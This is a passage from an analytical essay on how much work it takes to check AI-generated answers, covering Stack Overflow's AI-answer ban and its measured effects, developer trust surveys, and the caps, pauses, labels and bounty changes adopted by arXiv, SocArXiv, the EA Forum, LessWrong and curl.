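Quick checks find some of the errors in less time. Suppose a two-minute check catches 61% of errors, as in the experiment, and 2% of 1,000 answers are wrong. Quick checks of all the answers take 33 hours and find about 12 of the 20 errors. Careful checks take 417 hours and find all 20 at best, so each of the eight additional errors takes about 48 more hours of expert time to find.

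Checkers also reject correct answers by mistake, and this matters more when fewer answers are wrong. Suppose the quick checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, they throw out 305 wrong answers and 25 correct ones. If only 2% are wrong, they throw out 12 wrong answers and 49 correct ones.

The figures could be optimistic because they are based on the assumption that errors stay as easy to notice as they were in 2023. If models first stop making the most noticeable mistakes, the remaining ones will take longer to find. The GPT-4 test showed no sign of this, as the 15 wrong answers had the same kinds of errors as GPT-3.5's, but it was a small test of an early improvement. People may also read an answer less carefully after approving 49 correct ones in a row.

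Measuring accuracy also becomes more work for the same reason. A sample of 517 answers is enough to show that about half are wrong. To estimate a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, researchers would need about 3,000 answers. Labeling them at 25 minutes each would take 1,250 hours, nearly six times what the 2023 study needed.

### What developers report about trust and checking

Stack Overflow's annual developer survey shows how people who use AI at work see these problems. Its respondents are not a random sample because, as Our World in Data points out, people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey. The survey therefore probably underrepresents programmers who have replaced the site with a chatbot, and they may well trust AI more than those who still visit.

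In the 2025 survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to the results page quoted in ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) put the share who trusted it at 43% in 2024 and 42% in 2023. Stack Overflow's own announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), instead reported a fall from 40% to 29%. Some of the fall may be due to the survey's wording. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) said the 2025 survey had introduced a neutral option, which drew some respondents away from the other answers.

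The 2025 survey also asked what frustrated people about AI. On the results page, 66% chose solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI code takes more time. The company's announcement swapped the two figures, giving 66% for debugging. VentureBeat's figures match the results page. Neither figure measures how many hours people spend on corrections, or whether they saved more time than that by not writing the code themselves.

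In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, 26% of developers said AI saved them ten or more hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, which would make sense if the most experienced people do the hardest checking. But respondents were estimating their own savings, and people who have used AI for a year may not remember how long the work took without it.

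The 2026 Stack Overflow survey ran from 23 June to 5 August and had 30,903 valid responses, though the number varied by question (Antipov, 2026, *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*). Fewer than half of respondents answered the question about trust, which had new answer options. In Stack Overflow's published results (2026), 48.0% said they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions at work, and 12.3% didn't trust it for most work.

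The company announced that more than 87% of respondents now had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% includes the 16.3% who trust AI only for low-risk tasks and everyone who trusts it only when checking is easy. Many of these people could have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy and still hold the same view, so the increase is weak evidence of how trust has changed. Nearly half of the respondents said their trust in AI depends on how hard its output is to verify.

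The most common use of AI in development was generating code in areas the developer already knew, at 67%, while 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). A programmer can usually spot a mistake in familiar code before it does damage, but a mistake on a live system may reach customers before anyone notices it.

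Some developers check AI answers on Stack Overflow itself. In 2025, about 35% said some of their visits resulted from problems with AI. In 2026, 16% said they were visiting more often to check the source of AI answers, while 64% were visiting less for simple questions. The figures for the two years come from different questions, so they can't show a trend, although the company says the 16% is lower than the year before.

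The company has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells AI developers access to its archive, which it advertises as "verified, technical knowledge" that improves trust in AI. Its chief executive cited the low trust figures in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, an interview about the company's business. In 2025 the company described an emerging role for the site as "the human-verified source of truth for AI-generated code". For most answers, though, human verification has meant that some readers upvoted them or that the asker accepted them, and neither requires anyone to spend 25 minutes checking.

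## Contribution data, and what the ban itself changed

Stack Overflow relies on its users to check answers, and participation has collapsed since 2022. The site banned AI answers five days after ChatGPT's release, so working out the ban's effect requires first working out ChatGPT's.

### New questions since 2014

Anyone can count the site's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. Cornelißen published monthly totals from it in October 2026. The table's last column gives the average yearly change since the previous row.

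| Month | New questions | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 | −7% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −58% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −77% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −86% |

The decline began long before ChatGPT, and by November 2022 the monthly total had fallen by almost half. According to Cornelißen, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News blame the site's quick closing of questions and harsh tone with beginners. But the early decline was slow. If it had continued at 7% a year, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

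The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so every total is too low. The real decline is probably steeper than the totals suggest, because those for older months have had more time to shrink. Recent totals are still changing. The news site PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, but by late October the total for that month had fallen to 1,175. If deletions explain the difference, nearly a fifth of the July questions were removed within a few months.

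### Measuring ChatGPT's effect

To estimate how much of the decline ChatGPT caused, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences estimates this from a comparison group. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, including both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Suppose that weekly posts on similar sites that ChatGPT hardly affected fell from 10,000 to 9,000 (invented figures). Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would presumably have lost a tenth of its posts too, leaving 54,000. The estimated effect is the drop from 54,000 to 40,000, or 26%.

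The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, chose four comparison sites where ChatGPT was a poor substitute. The free ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics, so they chose MathOverflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange, which takes university-level questions. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so they also chose the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site.

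*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by an average of 15%, and by about 25% at the end of the six months. An earlier version had put the average at 16% and the final figure also at about 25%. The earlier version's summary led with the average and the published one with the final figure, so the effect can look as if it grew by half between versions, although the estimates hardly changed.

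The estimates are also less precise than they look. The standard error in the published version implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 24% for the average effect. The estimate for questions alone is a 10% decline, with an interval that includes zero.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT as well. They ended the analysis in May 2023 because the comparison stopped working once good models became available in Russia and China and AI got much better at mathematics. Most of the decline since ChatGPT's release happened after the period for which the comparison is valid.

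Their study includes MathOverflow only as part of the comparison group. They collected about 300,000 posts from its launch to June 2023, roughly one for every 190 on Stack Overflow. That total doesn't show change over time, so we can't tell from it whether research mathematicians have left the way programmers have.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, looked at visitors as well as posts. They combined the traffic of other popular websites into a stand-in that had closely matched Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer daily visitors than the stand-in predicted, a drop of 12%. They also compared the number of questions on 50 popular topics with the number in the same months a year earlier. In a 2023 draft, *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community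 Engagement*, they put the decline in questions at about 18% over four months.

Differences between topics make it less likely that something other than ChatGPT drove people away from Stack Overflow in the same months. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than average, and programming languages with more public code on GitHub, which ChatGPT had trained on, tended to lose more posts. Burtch and colleagues found little decline in questions about Amazon's cloud services or the software tool Docker, where an answer often depends on a company's private setup. This pattern fits people asking ChatGPT instead, since they would mainly do so for questions it could answer, while an unfriendly culture would probably have reduced posts on all these topics.

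### Why Reddit did not decline in the same way

Burtch and colleagues also looked at programming communities on Reddit and found no decline there. They suggested that people go to Reddit partly for company, which is harder for a chatbot to replace than a technical answer.

A larger study suggests that explanation is incomplete. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or practical advice, for example about law, money or computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities. In the hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, people mostly share projects. From December 2022 to May 2023, posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% from the same months a year earlier, relative to the change in the hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise.

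Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT existed, so the true effect had to be zero. For the advice communities, the false effects averaged almost zero, and the largest false rise was about 10%. An earlier study had reported an 8.3% decline in Reddit advice communities. For a real decline of that size to look like a 5.1% rise, an unrelated trend would have to push the estimate up by about 15%, which is more than the largest false rise at any of the 66 dates.

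The same test exposed a misleading result. In communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as one for simple explanations of complicated subjects, posts fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release. But these communities had been shrinking by about 18% a year for at least five years, so the drop is not strong evidence that people had switched to AI.

AI posts could also have hidden a decline in human posts. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts and estimated that the AI share had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. It would have had to rise by 5.1 points to hide an 8.3% decline. The posts were from 2021–22 and 2024–25, so the test covers a later period than the main comparison, when AI text should have been more common.

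Ibrahim and Zaki argue that existing trends could explain the earlier estimates, including the one for Stack Overflow. This is a fair warning about a decline of 15% or 25% over a few months, but an existing decline of 7% a year can't explain a 99% decline in under four years. They also write that no earlier study had used a comparison group that AI couldn't easily replace over the same months, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had chosen their four comparison sites for that reason.

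Their other criticism is stronger. When researchers compare Stack Overflow with other websites, the estimated effect of ChatGPT also includes the effects of anything that happened only on Stack Overflow, such as the ban of December 2022.

### Which users cut back

A site can lose many posts and still keep most of its ability to check answers if the people who leave are mostly beginners. Early studies disagreed about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how often their authors had posted before. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by only 8% among first-time authors, by about 22% among authors with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and by 15% among those with more than 100.

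Part of the disagreement may come from how each team defined a newcomer. Someone who opened an account in 2017 and first posted a question in 2023 has an old account but no earlier posts. If ChatGPT drove away people with new accounts while long-time readers still occasionally posted for the first time, both results could be right. The teams also used different comparison groups, and Burtch and colleagues looked only at people who asked questions.

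Experienced users matter more for checking, and they cut back on answers more than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a good answer brings less recognition when fewer people visit the site.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, separated people who mainly ask from people who mainly answer. They studied 926,739 users who had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release. Among those with at least ten posts, they classified users as producers if at least 80% of their posts were answers, and as consumers if at least 80% were questions. Only 2.2% of all users, or about 20,000 people, were producers, and 1.2% were consumers. About 95% had posted too little to classify.

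In the year after the release, producers, who had done most of the answering, posted fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. Consumers, who had little practice at answering, asked fewer questions and posted more answers, and askers accepted a smaller share of those.

Some of this shift would probably have happened anyway because of how the researchers chose the groups. Suppose someone who normally asks and answers equally often posted twelve questions and two answers in the year before ChatGPT. The researchers would classify that person as a consumer, and if the person returned to normal the next year, they would look like a consumer who had started answering more. The year used for sorting ended on the day of ChatGPT's release, so this effect would appear at the same time as any effect of ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues got similar results with other cutoffs, but any cutoff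 puts some people in a group because of one unusual year.

This problem doesn't explain another of their findings. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measured how similar users' answers were to its answers in meaning. After the release, consumers' answers became significantly more similar to the AI's. The ban was in force for almost all of that year, so at least some of these users were probably breaking it. Moderators also removed much less AI text during their two-month strike that year.

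### Separating the ban from ChatGPT

To measure the ban's effect, researchers would ideally compare the period when people had ChatGPT and were allowed to post its answers with the period after the ban. On Stack Overflow, the first period lasted only five days.

Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues tried to measure the ban's effect in *Unraveling the Impact*, published in *Information Systems Research*. They used difference-in-differences to compare Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community that the ban didn't cover. They measured the number of posts, their length and upvotes, and how complex and positive their language was.

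After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive than those on AskProgramming, and received more upvotes. The language of questions didn't noticeably change. The number of questions and answers fell, and fewer people seem to have posted for the first time.

The fall in posts is weak evidence against the ban, because ChatGPT could have caused it. Burtch and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's programming communities, so a comparison between the two sites would show a fall even without a ban. Suppose ChatGPT reduces Stack Overflow's posts from 100 to 80, the ban reduces them further to 76, and posts on Reddit's AskProgramming don't change. The comparison would show a 24% decline but not how much of it came from the ban.

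The longer answers have the same two possible causes. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) concluded from two years of data that ChatGPT made the site's questions harder, and its questions and answers longer, as people took their simpler problems elsewhere. Harder questions usually need longer answers, whether or not the site allows AI text.

Better votes could simply mean that moderators were deleting bad answers. The network's public data leave out deleted posts, so each bad answer that moderators remove raises the average score of the rest. The deletions would help readers, but the higher average wouldn't show that anyone had started writing better answers.

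Borwankar and colleagues ran two more tests to address the timing problem. One used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which began months after the tool was released. The timing is much better, but Italy blocked ChatGPT itself, while Stack Overflow only banned posting its output and users could still consult it. The results therefore show how people write without AI, which Stack Overflow's rule is meant to achieve but can't guarantee.

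The other test was an experiment in which 440 people responded to a described scenario. When the scenario restricted AI content, people made more effort to display their own knowledge. This is the best evidence that a ban can change how people write, because the researchers controlled the rule. But people may behave differently on a real site, where they can earn points and moderators may not catch them. An answer that displays more knowledge isn't necessarily more correct, and if it is also longer, it takes longer to check.

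### Bans on smaller sites

Other sites on the network banned AI text later than Stack Overflow, and on different dates, which makes the ban's effect easier to separate from ChatGPT's. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) identified 18 sites that had announced bans by April 2023. They matched 15 of these with 85 similar sites that hadn't, and compared the two groups week by week from ChatGPT's release. Users of both groups had access to ChatGPT throughout.

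They estimated that a ban increased the number of questions by 13% and didn't change the number of answers per question. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the 16% average.

Both effects came from sites about subjects like the arts, culture and everyday life. On science and technology sites, Ma and colleagues found no significant change in either measure. Stack Overflow can't have been among the matched sites, because the busiest one received about 525 questions in a week and Stack Overflow was getting about 25,000. The results for small technical sites are the closest available evidence of the ban's effect on Stack Overflow, and they don't show that it drove people away or brought them back.

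The 13% increase is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues found no significant effect across all the sites when they used another estimation method, designed for policies that start on different dates, though the effects on non-technical sites remained. They typically had only about five weeks of pre-ban data. Sites that chose to ban AI may also have differed from the others in ways that matching didn't remove.

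Ma and colleagues cite a different result from Wang and Zheng (2024), who studied mainly Stack Overflow and found that both questions and answers declined after the ban. But a study that relies mostly on Stack Overflow again has to separate the effect of the ban from that of ChatGPT's release less than a week earlier.

Ma and colleagues found the drop in quick accepted answers only on sites where ChatGPT's answers were more reliable, so some of the missing answers were probably good. But an asker can also accept a wrong answer, especially a fluent one that arrives within minutes, so accepted answers can fall without correct answers falling. In an invented example, 100 questions get 20 quick accepted answers before a ban, five of them wrong, and 16 afterwards, one of them wrong. The number of correct answers stays at 15. Acceptance rates alone can't show whether the real change was like this.

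### How much AI text remained after the bans

In their 2023 draft, Burtch and colleagues ran an AI detector on answers posted in the days around ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged 1–2% of answers from before the release as AI text. The share rose to 3.5%, fell on 5 December when Stack Overflow announced the ban, and then seemed to rise again. They concluded that the site could not effectively enforce the ban.

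The detector was too inaccurate to show how much AI text there was. Burtch and colleagues tested it on 500 human answers and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Even with a stricter cutoff than they used for the daily figures, only about 70% of the answers it flagged were by ChatGPT. The test set was half human and half AI, so the detector was about 2.3 times as likely to flag an AI answer as a human one. At that ratio, if it flagged 1.5% of human answers, it would flag only about 3.5% of AI answers. A rise in the share of answers flagged from 1.5% to 3.5%, taken literally, would mean that AI had written every new answer on Stack Overflow.

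That is impossible, so the detector must have worked differently on the site's answers than in the test. The daily figures suggest that AI text increased, briefly decreased and increased again, but they don't show by how much. The company's estimate for early 2023, based on saved drafts, was about 2.5%.

Ma and colleagues had more data and a comparison group. Their detector flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers posted across the network between ChatGPT's release and 8 April 2023. Before the bans, the flagged share was about the same on sites that later banned AI and on those that didn't. After the bans, it fell sharply on the sites with bans and rose slightly on the others. A detector that wrongly flags human text at a steady rate would misstate the share of AI answers in both groups but still show the difference between them.

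The bans therefore probably reduced the amount of AI text that readers saw, though some of it remained. They may not have reduced the amount people posted. Both studies used data from the Data Explorer, which omits answers that moderators have deleted. Suppose people post 40 AI answers a week both before and after a ban, and moderators start deleting 30 of them. The data will show a fall from 40 to 10. Readers are better off, but moderators still have 40 to find. If people had instead posted only 10, the data would look the same, but moderators would have much less to do.

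Votes are no better as a measure of what remained. Burtch and colleagues found that, among answers with at least one vote, the chance of a negative score rose by an average of about 2 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and by about 10 points after four months. The increase was largest in topics such as Docker and Excel, where people had kept asking questions. They suggested that ChatGPT was bad at these topics, so people still needed help from the site but sometimes got poor AI answers there.

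Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in contrast, found no change in the votes posts received in their first five weeks. They averaged over all posts, many of which get no votes, so they could easily have missed a modest increase in bad answers. Borwankar and colleagues found that answers received more upvotes after the ban, but they used a different comparison, with AskProgramming. A negative score also shows only that voters disliked an answer, so wrong AI answers that voters liked would count as an improvement in all three studies.

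### What the counts mean for checking

Fewer posts mean less work for the people who check them. But those people often write answers too, and if enough of them leave, a smaller share of posts gets checked.

Da Silva and colleagues counted activity on Stack Overflow in the five months before ChatGPT's release and the five months after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 674,425 | 578,115 | −14% |
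| Answers | 543,533 | 425,391 | −22% |
| Comments | 1,673,906 | 1,348,982 | −19% |
| Questions with an accepted answer | 212,775 | 157,187 | −26% |
| Questions without any answer | 249,617 | 248,703 | −0.4% |

People's willingness to help on the site fell faster than the demand for help. The site received about 96,000 fewer questions, but almost as many as before went unanswered, so the unanswered share rose from 37% to 43%. Comments, where readers often point out mistakes, also fell faster than questions. The counts don't show how much of this ChatGPT caused, because the second period included the year-end holidays and there is no comparison group.

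The questions that remained also seem to have been harder. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* reports longer questions and answers, and Burtch and colleagues found more long words in questions after ChatGPT's release, though word length is a crude measure of difficulty. If each answer takes longer to check, the work of checking falls by less than the number of posts.

In the following example, the number of answers halves and each one takes longer to check. The two right-hand columns differ only in how much time the experts still give. All the figures are invented.

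| | Before | Most experts stay | Most experts leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per week | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Minutes per check | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Hours of checking needed | 333 | 250 | 250 |
| Hours experts give | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| Share of answers checked | 60% | 72% | 32% |

The number of posts falls by the same 50% in both cases, but readers can rely on the site's answers more than before in one case and much less in the other. To tell which is closer to what happened on Stack Overflow, researchers would need to know how many hours experts still spend reading other people's answers, which the public counts don't record. The decline in answers by producers suggests that experts were giving less time by 2023. But someone who stops writing answers may still vote and comment, and someone who used to answer ten questions a week may now have more time to check other people's answers.

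The checking problem that moderators described in December 2022 is now much smaller. If each question received one answer, and each answer took 20 minutes to check, experts would have needed more than 36,000 hours to check the answers to the 109,120 questions from November 2022. They would need 323 hours for the 969 questions from September 2026, which forty volunteers could manage in a month by each giving two hours a week. At this volume, Stack Overflow could probably check every new answer if it still has a few dozen willing experts in the right subjects.

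But that would work only as long as few people post AI answers. Someone who spends one minute on each AI answer could reply to all 969 questions in about 16 hours, which would double the month's checking. The total number of posts can fall by 99% while an answer still takes one minute to generate and 20 minutes to check. That 19-minute difference is the same in 2022 and 2026, although the site's total workload is much smaller.

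Old posts also need checking. By June 2023, Stack Overflow had about 58 million posts, and some of their advice becomes wrong whenever a programming language or library changes. Cornelißen points out that later visitors used to add comments warning, for example, that a solution no longer works from version 3 onwards. With fewer visitors, there are fewer people to notice when an old answer stops working.

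## How other forums and archives ration checking

Stack Overflow has far less to check than it did in 2022, but volunteers elsewhere have far more. arXiv, an archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received about twice as many submissions in September 2026 as two years earlier. arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it.

If the bans on Stack Exchange came about because AI answers are less work to generate than to check, sites with other owners and no dispute between a company and its moderators should have had the same problem. If the network's own politics were the main cause, other sites would have had less reason to act. The five cases below can show what worried the people in charge and how each remedy works, but not how much difference it made, because none has a control group. All five attracted attention because something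 went wrong, so they leave out sites that coped quietly.

### arXiv's cap on papers

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI has made that limit uncertain, so arXiv introduced the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The 40,363 submissions in September produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

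Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submitted many low-quality papers, which took up so much of the moderators' time that other authors could wait days or weeks. Moderators check whether a paper fits the archive, meets scholarly standards and would interest specialists. They don't referee it, so their check takes much less work than establishing whether the paper is correct. Even so, there were too many papers for them to check promptly.

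Moderators can enforce a cap on submissions without working out who wrote them. Lindebaum (2026) recommends in *Journals should cap each author's submissions* that journals limit volume, because he thinks nobody can police a ban.

The cap is hardest on people who work alone. Avasthi (2026), who drafted her criticism of it with the AI model Claude, gives the example of a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers count toward the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up one of an author's two submissions for the month. Groups can get around the cap because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so five cooperating authors can submit ten papers a month. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and a business that sells fake papers could do the same.

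In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged nearly 3% a month. A cap on submissions per person can do little to offset such growth, even if nobody evades it. Suppose 1,000 people submit five papers each in a month and 35,000 submit one. A cap of two reduces the total from 40,000 to 37,000, but growth at the earlier rate would return it to 40,000 in under three months.

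The hours moderators spend on papers they reject may be a better measure of their burden than total submissions. If careless authors submit less and careful ones submit more, moderators could be better off even in a month with record submissions.

arXiv had also made three other changes within about a year. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. This leaves the checking to journals and conferences, and The Decoder reported that arXiv might extend the rule to other fields. In January 2026 it began to require first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, where an academic email address had been enough before, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

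In May, arXiv announced year-long suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, quoted by CERN Courier (2026), set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. A moderator can look up a reference in a minute or two, and if it doesn't exist, the author probably didn't check the rest of the paper either. The rule doesn't punish careful use of AI, but it will catch fewer careless authors as models stop inventing references.

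Avasthi would prefer arXiv to make checking easier. She wants authors to attach their data, code and records of what AI tools did, so that software can test whether the statistics follow from the data. Honest researchers could attach these with little extra work. But a purely theoretical paper may have no data to test, and someone who fabricates a dataset can make it match the paper perfectly.

### SocArXiv's pause on one subject

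SocArXiv, a smaller archive for the social sciences, has long applied only a minimal quality standard. An unoriginal paper with competent statistics would have passed a few years ago, when writing one took weeks. In November 2025, after receiving a record number of submissions and many AI-generated papers, the archive stopped accepting papers about AI models, including theories about AI's future and tests of models.

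The pause lasted about three months. The archive's director, Philip Cohen, said it was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage people to submit such papers elsewhere and allow time to write a policy. Moderators still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case, and made exceptions for papers that peer-reviewed journals had already accepted.

A moderator can usually tell a paper's subject from its abstract, which is much quicker than judging its quality or working out who wrote it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 submissions are about AI models, and 60 of those are worthless, as are 90 of the other 900. If assessing a paper takes ten minutes, including one minute to see its subject, the pause on papers about AI models saves 15 hours and keeps out 60 of the 150 worthless papers. It also turns away 40 good ones. These could include a sociologist's careful test of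 a chatbot, written without AI, while an AI-written paper on housing would get an ordinary review.

Cohen's announcement of the new policy gives no figures on submissions or moderators' hours, so it can't show whether the pause helped. He wrote that SocArXiv would insist on human judgment and would not defer to automated systems or enter an arms race with the people who run them. That avoids a detector's mistakes but leaves moderators with much of the work. He was also happy for authors to take their work elsewhere, such as to aiXiv, an archive that accepts papers produced by language models.

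SocArXiv's *AI policy* anticipates that models will be trained on its rules and then produce papers that comply with the letter of them. Stack Exchange's moderators kept their indicators of AI text secret to avoid a similar problem. SocArXiv published its rules anyway, partly to tell honest authors what it would not accept.

### Automatic labels on the Effective Altruism Forum

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, first asked authors to disclose AI writing. According to EA Forum (2026), some who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed they had substantially edited it.

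On 3 July 2026, the moderators announced that Pangram, the commercial detector that did well in the 2025 tests, would label posts automatically. Depending on its score, a post gets no label or one that describes it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabeled. Authors can dispute a label.

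The moderators considered a ban but decided against it because some writers find AI helpful and some readers don't mind it. They also didn't want to rely on votes alone, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained few ideas or none. If 100 people each spend five minutes on such a post before giving up, they lose more than eight hours in total. A label lets readers decide in a second whether to start.

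The AI label doesn't show whether a post is correct. A useful AI-written post stays on the site, but readers who skip everything labeled as AI will miss it. Writers can also see the label on a draft within seconds and keep rewording until it disappears, which takes some time but doesn't improve the argument.

One reader objected that text drafted by AI gets a label even if someone has checked every claim, while an AI's mistaken research gets none if an author restates it in their own words. Another replied that votes can sort good arguments from bad but can't show whether a person wrote the words, and that contact with other people was much of the reason to use the forum, so this second reader would want labels even if checking took no time.

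### Minimum effort and vouching on LessWrong

LessWrong's March 2025 policy set a minimum time of one minute per 50 words for authors who wrote with AI. They also had to add significant value, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and vouch for the result. AI text in a labeled, collapsible section was exempt if the rest of the post made sense without it.

For a 200-word programming answer, the minimum would be four minutes. If an answer takes one minute to generate and an expert needs 20 to check it, the rule would narrow the gap between the author's time and the expert's from 19 minutes to 16. Nobody else can see how long an author spent, so the rule slows down only people who follow it. Vouching could do more, because an author who vouches for a false claim can lose readers' trust, but only if somebody finds the error.

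In March 2026 the forum replaced this policy with a rule that AI text must go in labeled blocks. According to LessWrong, the rule also covers human text that AI has substantially edited and AI text that a person has revised. It exempts light AI editing and research that authors describe in their own words. Moderators run automated detection on text outside the blocks, according to a discussion on LessWrong.

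An established author on LessWrong complained that several of their popular posts would need a label that made them look like slop, and offered to vouch for the content instead. A moderator replied that he basically didn't trust people to make that judgment, though he thought these posts were fine. He later added that many experienced users got it wrong too, though less often than newcomers.

Another contributor to the thread finished two-thirds of a long series by dictating drafts and having Claude clean them up, and noticed nothing wrong at the time. On rereading, the contributor found the text "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence. The contributor mostly blamed the dictation for lacking detail. This is one person's experience, but it shows that an author can vouch for a text in good faith and be wrong.

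The moderators also wanted posts to be testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised them, readers learn something only if the author really was surprised. A model can generate the same sentence when nobody was surprised, and checking the result won't reveal that.

### Removing the reward for reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, have to take every security report seriously. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, most AI-generated reports they received were nonsense, but it took them time to determine this.

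In a talk covered by the technology news site LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described his attempts to curb AI-written security reports. A form asking people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but didn't stop the reports. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties, which are rewards for security reports.

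This leaves reports just as easy to write but less worthwhile to send. If someone can generate a report in a minute and thinks it has a 1 in 200 chance of earning $1,000, the expected payment is $5 a minute, so sending dozens makes sense. Without a bounty, the only reward is credit for finding a flaw. People who find real flaws also lose their payment, though Joshua Rogers, who is well known for finding bugs with AI, supported the decision.

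Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban based on whether AI was used would have excluded these reports if people had obeyed it. Maintainers still have to check what even a good tool finds. In May 2026, they went through five findings from a scan with an Anthropic model and confirmed one vulnerability. Three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

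Ending the bounties may have deterred careless reporters, which would help explain why reports had improved by then, even as their number grew. But AI tools were also improving in the same months, so the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### How the remedies compare with a ban

| Remedy | Fewer submissions? | Harder to submit? | Easier to check? | Correct, useful AI-assisted work |
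|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (Stack Overflow) | Possibly, if people expect removal | Only for those who disguise AI text | Yes, if authorship is easier to judge than correctness | Removed |
| Cap (arXiv) | Only from prolific submitters | Not for the first two papers | No | Accepted if disclosed, but a third paper waits |
| Pause (SocArXiv) | Possibly, on one subject | No | Yes, on that subject | Usually refused if about AI models |
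| Labels (EA Forum) | Possibly, if authors dislike labels | Slightly, for those who reword | No, but readers can skip posts | Stays, with a label |
| Effort and vouching (LessWrong, 2025) | Possibly, from honest authors | Yes, for honest authors | Only if authors catch their own errors | Stays |
| No bounty (curl) | Probably fewer careless ones | No, but less rewarding | No | Accepted, without payment |

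None of these remedies makes it easier to tell whether a given piece of work is correct, except where authors do some of the checking first. The ban and the pause replace that check with an easier one, so they lose good work. The cap and the labels lose less of it, but moderators or readers still have to judge whatever they choose to read.

The people who run arXiv, SocArXiv and curl complained about the time volunteers lose to worthless submissions, and the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators worried about readers' time. None of them had Stack Exchange's history of conflict. This is fairly good evidence that sites restrict AI text because it takes less work to produce than to check, although workload is also an easier reason to give in public than dislike of AI.

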